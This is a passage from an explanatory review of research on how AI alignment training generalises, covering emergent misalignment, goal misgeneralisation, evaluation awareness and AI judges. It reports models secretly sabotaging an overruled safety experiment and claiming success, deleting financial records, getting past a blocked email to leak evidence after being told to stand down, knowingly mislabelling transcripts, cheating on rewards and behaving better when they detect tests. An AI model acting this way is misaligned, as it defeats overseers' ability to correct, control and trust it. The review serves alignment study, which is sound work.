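One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been turned into mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a constitution were at 60% by then and had caught up after 120 steps. A constitution without any rule against harm slowed the rise about as much, so the rule itself doesn't seem to have caused the delay. In the other experiment, the models with a constitution learned to cheat on coding tasks, although they still cheated less than the original model on a set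 of short written tasks.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave no reasons with one that did, and found little difference. Before the harmful training, none of the constitutions improved behaviour on the agentic misalignment test, and two made it slightly worse. After it, 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is only a small weapon, compared with 34% for the original model. Li and colleagues had found that explanations reduced this same failure, but the benefit may not last if later training rewards the model for finding excuses.

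This result may not generalise far, because the model is fairly small and the reasons in the constitution were strange. It told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which gives the model little reason to avoid harm that nobody will find out about. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating. Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident, and enough of those rewards can apparently outweigh any head start from a good constitution, as with the honest and instrumental policies.

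### Why these methods might work

Three explanations seem plausible, and they lead to different expectations about where a model will fail next.

The first explanation is that the model learns principles and applies them to new cases. This fits the large effect of adding better reasoning to the test-like scenarios, and the result from the small Qwen models. But the extra rules also helped in Li and colleagues' experiments, and the reasons made little difference in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's health conversations also had wide effects without any documents explaining the principles behind them.

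The second is that training changes the model's picture of the assistant's character. People who are honest about medicine tend to be honest about other things, and a model can learn this from human writing. Rewarding it for honest medical answers might therefore teach it that the assistant is honest in general, which would make it more honest when it writes code. The stories, the health conversations and the effect of the name Claude all fit this explanation quite well. It might also explain emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general.

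Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a common factor by comparing the scores of many OpenAI models. The average correlation between any two alignment evaluations was only 0.107. The strongest single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. So there seems to be something like a general character, but other factors account for most of the differences between models on these tests.

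The third explanation is wider coverage. The new data may happen to include more of the features that matter, such as tools, long instructions and conflicts of interest. This is the most natural explanation for the effect of the unused tools. It doesn't explain why the same conversations didn't improve OpenAI's model when it was rewarded for general helpfulness, or why advice without the final rewrite hardly helped.

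All three explanations could be partly true, and a developer can test for each. If the good behaviour depends on the character, the assistant may behave worse under another name or in another role, so the developer should repeat the password test using the retailer's own name for the assistant. If it depends on coverage, problems are likely in formats that the training left out, such as a job that several agents share. If the model has learned a principle, it should also recognise when the principle doesn't apply, and use a password that its owner has properly given it.

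People can judge the behaviour in all of these experiments. Anyone who reads the transcript can see that blackmail is wrong, and the only difficulty was that nobody had trained the model in that kind of situation. Methods that carry good behaviour over from chat to email might not carry it over from questions people can answer to questions they can't. The final rewrite would be a particular problem for those questions. It worked because Claude could already tell which advice was closer to the constitution, and people could read the result and disagree. If no person could evaluate a plan, the developers would have to trust the rewriting model's judgement on the same kind of question where they were hoping to train good judgement.

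## Predicting what else a model will learn from its training

Training a model on conversations about health made it cheat less at programming, and training Claude on advice to users made it less likely to blackmail people. The developers had hoped for effects like these, but had to train and test the models to find out whether they would occur. Testing works as long as people can judge the results, but if nobody can, the developers need to predict what a training set will teach.

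So far they often can't, and some of the surprises have been unpleasant.

### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a set of eight such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as answers that favoured harming or controlling people. The original model almost never answered like this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

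They also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code and had no such effect. In the other, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. This had almost no effect either, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. What the code implies about the assistant seems to matter.

Researchers have since reported that many other datasets cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 from earlier work, on subjects from law and finance to sport. One of them teaches a model unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

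The percentage of bad answers a study reports depends heavily on its judging instructions. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied two sets of instructions to the same 547,156 answers to medical and DIY questions. Under their own instructions, 25.4% of the answers counted as unsafe, while only 4.3% counted as misaligned under those from Betley's group.

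Developers could avoid most of these datasets by not training on deliberately bad answers. But Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that training on realistic programming tasks can cause the same problem. Their model learned to cheat by getting the reward without doing the work, and then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, including sabotage. The researchers had first taught it about ways to cheat, so the cheating wasn't entirely accidental, but they had taken the tasks from Anthropic's real training.

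The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training in chat conversations. Its behaviour in chat looked fine afterwards, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### A bad character, or similar inputs

There are two main explanations for emergent misalignment.

According to the persona explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects one that would plausibly have written the training examples. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, but someone who writes the same code for a class probably isn't. This explains Betley's second control well. It also fits MacDiarmid's finding that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.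 Other researchers have looked for such characters inside models by comparing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, when it behaves well and when it behaves badly. The difference gives a direction that they can use to make the model behave better or worse.

The other explanation is ordinary generalisation. A model that has learned to give bad answers to some inputs also gives bad answers to similar ones. This doesn't require a change in the model's character.

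Suppose the retailer fine-tunes its assistant on old customer emails, including some in which staff said a recalled heater was safe. If training selects a careless character, the assistant might also become careless with the stock records. If the harm mostly stays near the training inputs, the retailer should worry first about questions on other products, such as kettles and ladders.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue for ordinary generalisation. (This is a different group from the one that ran the cheese experiments.) They predict which questions a model will answer badly from measurements they can make before the harmful training:

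1. Run the original model on the questions in the training set. For each question, record the activations at one of the middle layers when the model reaches the last token. This gives a list of several thousand numbers.
2. Average these lists to get the centre of the training set.
3. Run the original model on a new question and record its activations in the same way.
4. Calculate the distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the new list and the centre.

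If each list had two numbers, the centre might be (3, 4). A question at (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96, so its distance is 0.04. A question at (−4, 3) is at right angles to the centre, so its distance is 1.

To test the measure, they fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They gave each model 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, all of which could be answered harmfully. Another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the questions by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average score with its distance.

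A Spearman correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Over 12 combinations of model and training set, the average reported correlation was −0.73, so questions closer to the training set tended to get worse answers. For the models without the harmful training, the average was only −0.07. The nearby questions were therefore not just ones that any model answers badly.

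This is a strong result for such a simple measure, but there are three reasons to discount it a bit. The researchers report the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern appears in many others. Averaging over groups removes noise, so predictions for single questions would probably be worse. For the three advice datasets, the nearby questions were also more open-ended, which may make harmful answers easier to give.

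The measure also fails when only the wording changes. Li and colleagues paraphrased Betley's eight questions or added random tokens to the end. These changes sometimes made a large difference to how evil the answers were, but the correlations with distance were between −0.23 and 0.07. A more complicated measure did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but calculating it required the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 questions, so it can't be used before training.

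A more basic limitation is that the distance depends only on the questions. If a developer trains one model on bad answers to medical questions and another on good answers to the same questions, every distance is the same for both models. The measure can therefore suggest where a harmful dataset will cause harm, but not whether a dataset is harmful.

**Does this refute the persona explanation?** Li and colleagues think so, and they have three more pieces of evidence:

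- **Format.** They rewrote some of the datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. For example, the model's taste in music became the output of a short program. The code versions caused less misalignment in every case, by 52.5% on average. A reader would draw much the same conclusions about the author's character from either version.
- **Directions.** They extracted the direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had acquired the same bad character, this should have helped. Instead, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.
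- **Instructions.** They told models without the harmful training to act as an evil character. The average correlation between distance and evilness over four models was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of those models.

The last comparison is weaker than the averages suggest. The figures for the four instructed models were −0.08, −0.28, −0.66 and 0.69. In the model with −0.66, distance predicted the instructed character's behaviour as well as it predicted the effects of fine-tuning.

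The evidence about directions is more convincing, but it only counts against the idea that all these datasets share a single bad character. There could be several characters, and a character might depend on the setting, as with a man who is rude only when he is driving. The similarity explanation doesn't easily account for Betley's second control, since mentioning a class changes the request only slightly. Both explanations probably describe part of what happens. In MacDiarmid's experiments, cheating spread to quite different behaviour, which suggests something like a character. But the chat training mostly repaired behaviour in chat, so similarity seems to matter too.

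### Which values affect each other

A developer who writes a constitution also needs to know whether training on one of its values will strengthen or weaken the others. This isn't always obvious. Researchers have found that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic and less accurate.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained separate models to follow each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They used four base models and two training methods, and judged the predictions on the 49 values trained with both methods. They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions.

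Each effect's score is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a base model acts honestly in 60% of scenarios that involve honesty. If training it to be considerate raises this to 70%, it has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the score is 0.25. If the rate instead falls to 45%, the model has lost a quarter of its honest choices, so the score is −0.25.

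The simplest way to predict these scores is to compare written descriptions of the values, but this hardly worked, with a correlation of 0.05. The better methods have a model produce responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, then use the difference between its activations on the two. If the differences for two values point in similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. The best of these methods had a correlation of 0.45.

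These methods give the same prediction in both directions, but the real effects can differ. Training on honesty might make a model more considerate without the reverse being true. Liu and colleagues estimate that this asymmetry limits any such method to a correlation of about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is far better than the result of reading the descriptions, but it explains only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

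Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on random sets of six values each, then inserted a response that violated those values into each model's conversations. Models whose six values had more similar activations were more likely to return to their values afterwards. The correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.12 when similarity was measured from descriptions. This may be accurate enough to compare drafts of a constitution, so a developer could look for values that fit badly together before paying for the training.

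The range of shifts was fairly narrow. All the values came from one document, and the tests for every value were short scenarios with two possible actions. The study doesn't show whether the same method would predict what an agent does during a week of work.

### From one rate to another

Mukherjee and colleagues ask, more specifically, whether a developer can use a model's rate of bad answers on the subject it was trained on to work out its rate on another subject.

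They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice. The unsafe models learned from questions about medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered subjects such as cooking, DIY and cybersecurity. The researchers varied the learning rate and other training settings, which produced models with very different rates of bad advice. For each pair of subjects, they fitted the formula

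Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale the results lie close to a straight line. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the DIY rate would be about 61%.

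To test whether the line works for new models, they fitted it to four of the five models and predicted the results for the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's own average. This baseline is demanding, since a forecaster wouldn't know that average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

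But the predictions for unsafe advice did worse than the baseline in 7 of 50 tests. The predictions for one model trained on extreme sports scored −6.81 on cooking. The model's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, which made the baseline very hard to beat, but the predictions were also wrong by about 14 points.

The line shows why some common precautions don't help. Developers often use regularisation, which limits how much training changes a model, in the hope that it will learn only what they want. In these experiments, regularisation mostly moved models along the same line, so the bad advice spread less only because the models had learned less of it.

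Changing which layers the researchers trained worked better. They compared models where they had trained only the last three layers with models where they had trained only the first three. When both gave unsafe advice on the training subject at least half the time, the model with its last three layers trained usually gave less unsafe advice on other subjects, by a median of 28 percentage points. But sycophancy spread to other subjects at nearly the same rate whichever layers they trained.

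All the tests asked for advice in chat, so they measured transfer from one subject to another. MacDiarmid's results suggest that transfer from chat to agentic tasks is harder.

### What remains from earlier training

Developers train a model in many stages, and an earlier stage can change what the model learns from a later one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents small enough to train in large numbers.

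Brown and Young trained 298 agents, each to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of them again with a different object. To see which objects the agents preferred to reach first, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been a goal in training.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Scores given to each object based on three-quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs that weren't close. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first goal after training on the second.

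Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a value. Training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to some target. In a simplified version, suppose the target is 2 and all the values start at 0:

| Stage | Blue | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a blue cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After further training on a red cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent already likes crosses when the second stage begins, so it needs to learn less about red. If it later has to choose between a blue diamond and a red diamond, this model predicts that it will usually choose the blue one, whereas somebody who knew only that the last stage rewarded red would expect it to choose the red one.

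The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. Its 57 parameters are the same for every agent. Brown and Young measured its error with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match what the agents do. For agents not used to fit the model, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probabilities to every outcome and 0.207 for a version that considered only the last goal. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's choices left an error of 0.092, so the model achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement over equal probabilities.

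The researchers also fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. This is a more useful test than predicting another agent of the same kind, because the method hadn't seen that kind of training history. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model in most tests, so the model may not capture the effects of order very well. The researchers also knew which features to include because people had built the mazes out of colours and shapes, whereas nobody has a similar list of features for a language model.

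*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training a language model on documents can link two behaviours without any obvious change in the model. When developers later fine-tune the model on one behaviour, the other, which may be harmful, appears too. Nobody could find this link by reading only the fine-tuning data.

### Reading the data before training

A more direct method is to have an AI system read a dataset and predict what a model will learn from it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests this. The forecaster gets the dataset, a description of the model, and a type of failure, such as deception. It then estimates the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will make this failure meaningfully more common.

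The forecasts were well above chance. They also beat a simple forecaster based on how weaker models behaved after training on the same data. This is a good sign, because trying a dataset on a small model first is an obvious precaution. But according to the paper, the forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to use for choosing training data.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a reader of this kind to judge how harmless a dataset looks. The reader sees the whole dataset and lists the changes it expects in the model, including on unrelated questions. Each prediction must be specific enough to test. A developer could use such a list even if many predictions were wrong. For example, if the reader predicts that the retailer's assistant will become careless with passwords, the developer can test for that on a spare computer before the retailer uses the assistant.

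### When nobody can check the outcome

These methods differ in how much somebody has to know about the new cases:

| Method | What it needs | Can it be used when nobody can judge the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training questions | The original model and the new questions | Yes, but it only ranks the questions |
| Similarity between values | Responses that support and oppose each value | Only if somebody can recognise such responses |
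| Line between two subjects | Rates of bad answers on both subjects, from earlier models | No |
| Model of training history | Choices that similar agents made in test environments | No, unless people can interpret the choices |
| Forecast from reading the data | The dataset and a description of the model | Yes, but nobody can find out whether the forecast was right |

The predictor that learns from an hour of human thought has to predict ten weeks of it. A developer can't fit a line between the two, because the rate for ten weeks is missing. They could borrow a line from two similar tasks, such as predicting a minute of thought and a day. But the lines differ between pairs of subjects, and sometimes between models. When unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine, the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. The developer couldn't tell which of these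 slopes was closest to the true one for their predictor.

If the distance measure shows that the ten-week questions are far from anything in the training set, that is a reason to worry, but closeness should not be reassuring. By most measures, n = 40 is very close to n = 39, yet the rule "always answer prime" fails at n = 40. In addition, Li and colleagues measured how bad behaviour spreads, and good behaviour may not fade with distance in the same way.

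Predicting whether a model will learn Christiano's intended policy or his instrumental one is harder still, because both fit the same dataset. A forecaster would have to know which of the two the model tends to learn, and that depends on all its earlier training. The maze experiments suggest that this kind of dependence can be predictable, but they involved only ten features and at most two stages of training.

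A forecast that is usually within 10 percentage points of the actual result is useful for deciding what to test, but it is also too inaccurate to rule out a model deleting the backups once in 1,000 jobs.

Prediction may still be easier than judging a model's answers, because a forecaster can predict that the model will copy its evaluators' mistakes without knowing the right answer to any particular question. But if developers test a forecaster only on failures people can recognise, and then use it for failures they can't, they are again relying on transfer. They could test it on something closer to the real problem by having it predict, before training, how many of a weak supervisor's mistakes a strong student will copy. None of the experiments on distance, values, personas or mazes tried this, although researchers who run weak-to-strong experiments already have the right answers needed to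 score the predictions.

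## Recognising failed transfer in use

Because forecasts of what a model will learn are still rough, some failures of transfer will show only once people are using the model. The retailer can't retrain its assistant or read its activations, but it can see what the assistant does and decide what it has access to. That is enough to catch some failures, but others look like success, sometimes even to the people whose job is to check.

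### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still got past the monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

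They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps the skills it had in training but uses them for a different goal. Running into the monsters would have been a capability failure, which they counted separately.

An agent whose skills transfer but whose intended goal doesn't is usually more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use those skills to bring about outcomes the incompetent agent would never reach. The failure is also harder to notice. Suppose that whenever the assistant practised moving stock records, the job ended when the totals in the two systems matched. During the real job, somebody books a delivery of 300 kettles into the new system. If the assistant has learned to make the totals match, it may delete the record of the kettles, and the final check will pass. An assistant that couldn't use the new system would produce error messages, which are easier to notice.

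Success rates can hide this kind of failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a crude policy that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in the way. In one level, the trained agent had the coin in view behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall for ever. An operator should therefore compare a system's success rate with that of a policy that ignores the goal.

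Langosco and colleagues think that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills and another goal that correlates with the intended one throughout training. Almost every real task meets both conditions. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the training levels had already varied in many other ways, so somebody had to realise that the coin's position mattered before making either change.

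It isn't always clear whether an agent has learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, but they might never have considered the question.

The retailer can look for such cases by asking when the usual sign of success would differ from the actual aim, and then creating that situation on a spare computer. For example, it could simulate a delivery in the middle of the job.

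In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope", according to an investigation quoted in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026). *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face thinks the agents were after the answers, the evaluation organisation METR thinks they were mostly curious about the scorer, and OpenAI thinks they believed the scorer also required a particular method. None of these explanations is in itself failed generalisation, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as one of several possible mechanisms, none of them established.

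### Good conduct in one setting and bad in another

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's newer models had perfect scores on the original blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures. They wrote scenarios about invented organisations and used Petri, the automated auditor, to play the people in them. They present four case studies.

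In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro runs experiments for an AI safety team that wants to remove some of a model's representations connected with introspection. According to the backstory, Gemini objected and the project lead overruled it. Gemini supplies a file of zeros in place of the one that specifies what to remove. The run finishes normally but removes nothing, and Gemini reports success. It admits what it did only when the project lead asks whether the run used the approved file and whether the summary leaves out any local changes.

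In the second, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his start-up. It sends investors a figure that the company's lawyer hasn't approved, then deletes the spreadsheet line that records a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refuses when he asks it to rewrite the board minutes. In some other runs, it recognised the problem and declined to send the figure. In others, it went to the other extreme and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop.

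In the third, Claude Opus 4.5 assists a safety team in a fictional version of Anthropic and finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. It raises the matter internally, and management tells it to stand down. After the release, it tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. It then gives the evidence to a nervous junior researcher, offers her every document it has if she decides to act, and drafts the question she posts in a channel used by other AI companies. It also tells her several times that she doesn't have to do anything.

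The fourth concerns Claude models that graded other models' transcripts and knowingly gave the wrong grade.

Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs of the first scenario and hid it in 11 of those runs. Only one of the 11 other models hid anything, and it did so in one run, but many blocked or changed the experiment and said so. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment and said so in 13 of 20 runs. In the second scenario, GPT-5.5 tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

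These figures are not suitable for ranking the models. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they never found a version in which that model would fail more often. Twenty runs is also so few that a model with no failures could still fail about 16% of the time.

The four cases also don't all show that safety training failed to carry over. Gemini and GPT-5.5 never had Anthropic's training, so their behaviour is no evidence about it. The coaching and the false grades are better evidence, because both came from Claude models with perfect scores on the blackmail test or from their successors. In both cases, the model was defending something Anthropic presumably wants it to care about, such as honesty about safety. That concern seems to have carried over to the new setting without the limits on what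 the model may do about it.

The right fix depends on whether the model noticed the problem. If GPT-5.5 overlooked the fraud, a clearer warning in its instructions might help. If a model saw the problem and acted alone, it needs fewer permissions. The project lead's questions are also worth copying, because they were specific enough that an honest answer would reveal the change. But having a simple program compare the file with the approved one would have been safer, since that doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

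### Good conduct that depends on recognising a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to scheme (secretly pursue unintended goals). They taught models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training.

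This would be one of the best results on transfer so far, except that the models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing their alignment. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and that models took more of them when unaware. So they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

For example, suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%, although the rate in ordinary use, where it has no reason for suspicion, is 5%.

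Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the test rose from 0% to about 7%. This suggests that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the test, although interfering with its activations might also change its behaviour for other reasons. The 7% rate is still far below the highest rates of earlier models, so most of the improvement seems to be real.

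Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models. Some transcripts came from tests and some from real use, and the models were asked which were which. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Models can often tell the difference when asked, but these results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted.

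A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This difference may partly reflect subject and style, since the tests consisted of benchmark questions. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and prompts with more test-like activations were hardly more likely to produce an answer that mentioned a test.

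Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test, but also cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini hid its interference in seven of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in four of the other eight. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may even behave worse, because it believes nobody real would suffer.

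A model can behave differently in tests without doing so strategically. It may have learned good behaviour only on prompts that look like tests, as the CoinRun agent learned to look for coins only at the end of the level. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this from strategic adaptation and points out that the two look the same within the evaluation. The test result is equally unreliable for the retailer in both cases, but a developer needs to know which it is because the remedies differ.

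More realistic tests help, up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet. The retailer has less of a problem because it has records of real work, so it can run the password test inside a copy of last month's job, with nothing else changed. It should vary the scenario each time, in case descriptions of the old one have reached the model's training data.

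The retailer can also check a random sample of real jobs after they finish. If 2% of those jobs contain a serious fault when the test results suggested 0.1%, the tests are missing something, whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

### Errors that the evaluator shares

All of this assumes that an evaluator who looks at the right transcript will see and report the problem. Often the evaluator is another AI model, which may have the same weakness as the one it is checking.

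Lynch and colleagues tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses its operator's instructions, for example to help maintain a surveillance system. Other models had to judge whether Sonnet had followed the instructions. It hadn't, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". But the judges were also told that transcripts with this label would serve as negative examples, training future models not to refuse. The table shows how often two Claude models gave the wrong label.

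| What the judge was told | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts become negative examples | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" transcripts become negative examples | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with the option of declining to label | 4.4% | 16.7% |

Since the transcripts were the same throughout, the judges must have been responding to what would happen to the labels, and this was explicit in some of their reasoning. But the lower rates in the last two rows don't all mean better labels. With the stricter definition, Opus 4.8 was right 92.2% of the time, but Mythos Preview mostly gave no usable label. When they could decline, the Claude models mostly did, and none gave the correct label.

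GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave the wrong label between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time under the conditions in the first row. This doesn't make them better judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues picked transcripts about issues that Claude models treat as morally important, and other models may treat different issues that way.

This is a fairly mild version of the problem, because anyone who read the judges' reasoning could see what had happened. But if a judge really misses an error, its reasoning will look fine.

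It also shows why a second check may be worth less than it seems. Suppose one model catches 90% of the assistant's faults. If a second catches 90% of those the first misses, only 1% get through. If the second misses exactly the same faults as the first, 10% get through, the same as with one check, even though the retailer has paid for two.

A judge from a different developer is therefore usually a better choice than a copy of the assistant. The retailer should not tell the judge what will happen to its labels, and should let it decline. The retailer can also plant known faults in some transcripts and count how many the judge finds. But this tests the judge only on faults that people know how to plant, and a model trained on human writing may also share people's blind spots.

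Some errors show up later. The retailer's staff count the kettles by hand once a year, and the count will reveal a wrong record even if every model and manager had approved it. There is no similar check on the model that predicts the result of ten weeks of thought, unless somebody spends the ten weeks thinking.

### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

People who can't judge an answer can still notice that the question is unlike anything in the training data. A developer can measure this, for example by the question's distance from the training questions, and flag anything above a threshold for human review.

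Such flags are mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, and 20 of them are unfamiliar in a way that matters. The detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the ordinary requests. That produces 19 correct flags and 499 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the flags are correct. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 43 hours of staff time a day. After a week, the staff would probably approve every flagged request without reading it.

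Raising the threshold increases the share of flags that are genuine, but the detector misses more unfamiliar requests. If it then flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and 70% of unfamiliar ones, there are 64 flags a day, and about 22% are genuine. It misses six unfamiliar requests a day instead of one.

It may be better to keep the original threshold and apply it only where a mistake would do lasting harm. Suppose that 200 of the day's requests would lead the assistant to do something it can't undo, including ten of the unfamiliar ones. The detector would flag nine or ten of those ten and about as many of the other 190. About half of the flags would be genuine, and checking them all would take about an hour and a half.

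Even a genuine flag shows only that the input is unfamiliar, and models handle many unfamiliar inputs well. A failure that raises no flag is more worrying, and this can happen when the input looks familiar, as with the primes at n = 40.

### Asking people to choose between explanations

Disagreement among models is another warning sign, but models with the same training may agree because they have all learned the same wrong rule, as the tank classifiers did. Some researchers therefore train models to fit the labels while penalising them for relying on the same features.

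Armstrong and colleagues used a method of this kind on CoinRun. Their agent went through the following steps:

1. It trained on the usual levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, without receiving any reward.
3. It produced two possible reward functions that both fitted its training. One rewarded getting the coin, and the other rewarded reaching the end.
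4. It showed a person a typical high-scoring picture for each, and the person chose the coin.
5. It trained on the new levels, using the chosen reward function.

The agent then got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. A cautious version, which tried to do well on the average of the two reward functions without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%.

A single answer from a person made a substantial difference because the agent asked the question that its training had left open. But the researchers' company ran the test itself, and it owns the algorithm and hasn't published it. The case was also easy, with only two explanations, one of them correct, and pictures that made the choice obvious. The retailer could make a similar choice if the assistant explained what each reading of its instructions would mean for the kettles. Choosing between two strategies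 of 4,000 commands each would be much harder.

If the assistant asks a question at three in the morning, it should also leave the stock records in a state where nothing gets worse before somebody answers.

### Armstrong's value generalisation

Stuart Armstrong has since argued that AI systems need an explicit method for extending human values to situations no human has encountered. He calls this value generalisation and divides it into three abilities: noticing that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values, working out which concepts apply to it, and making a good decision while continuing to question that decision.

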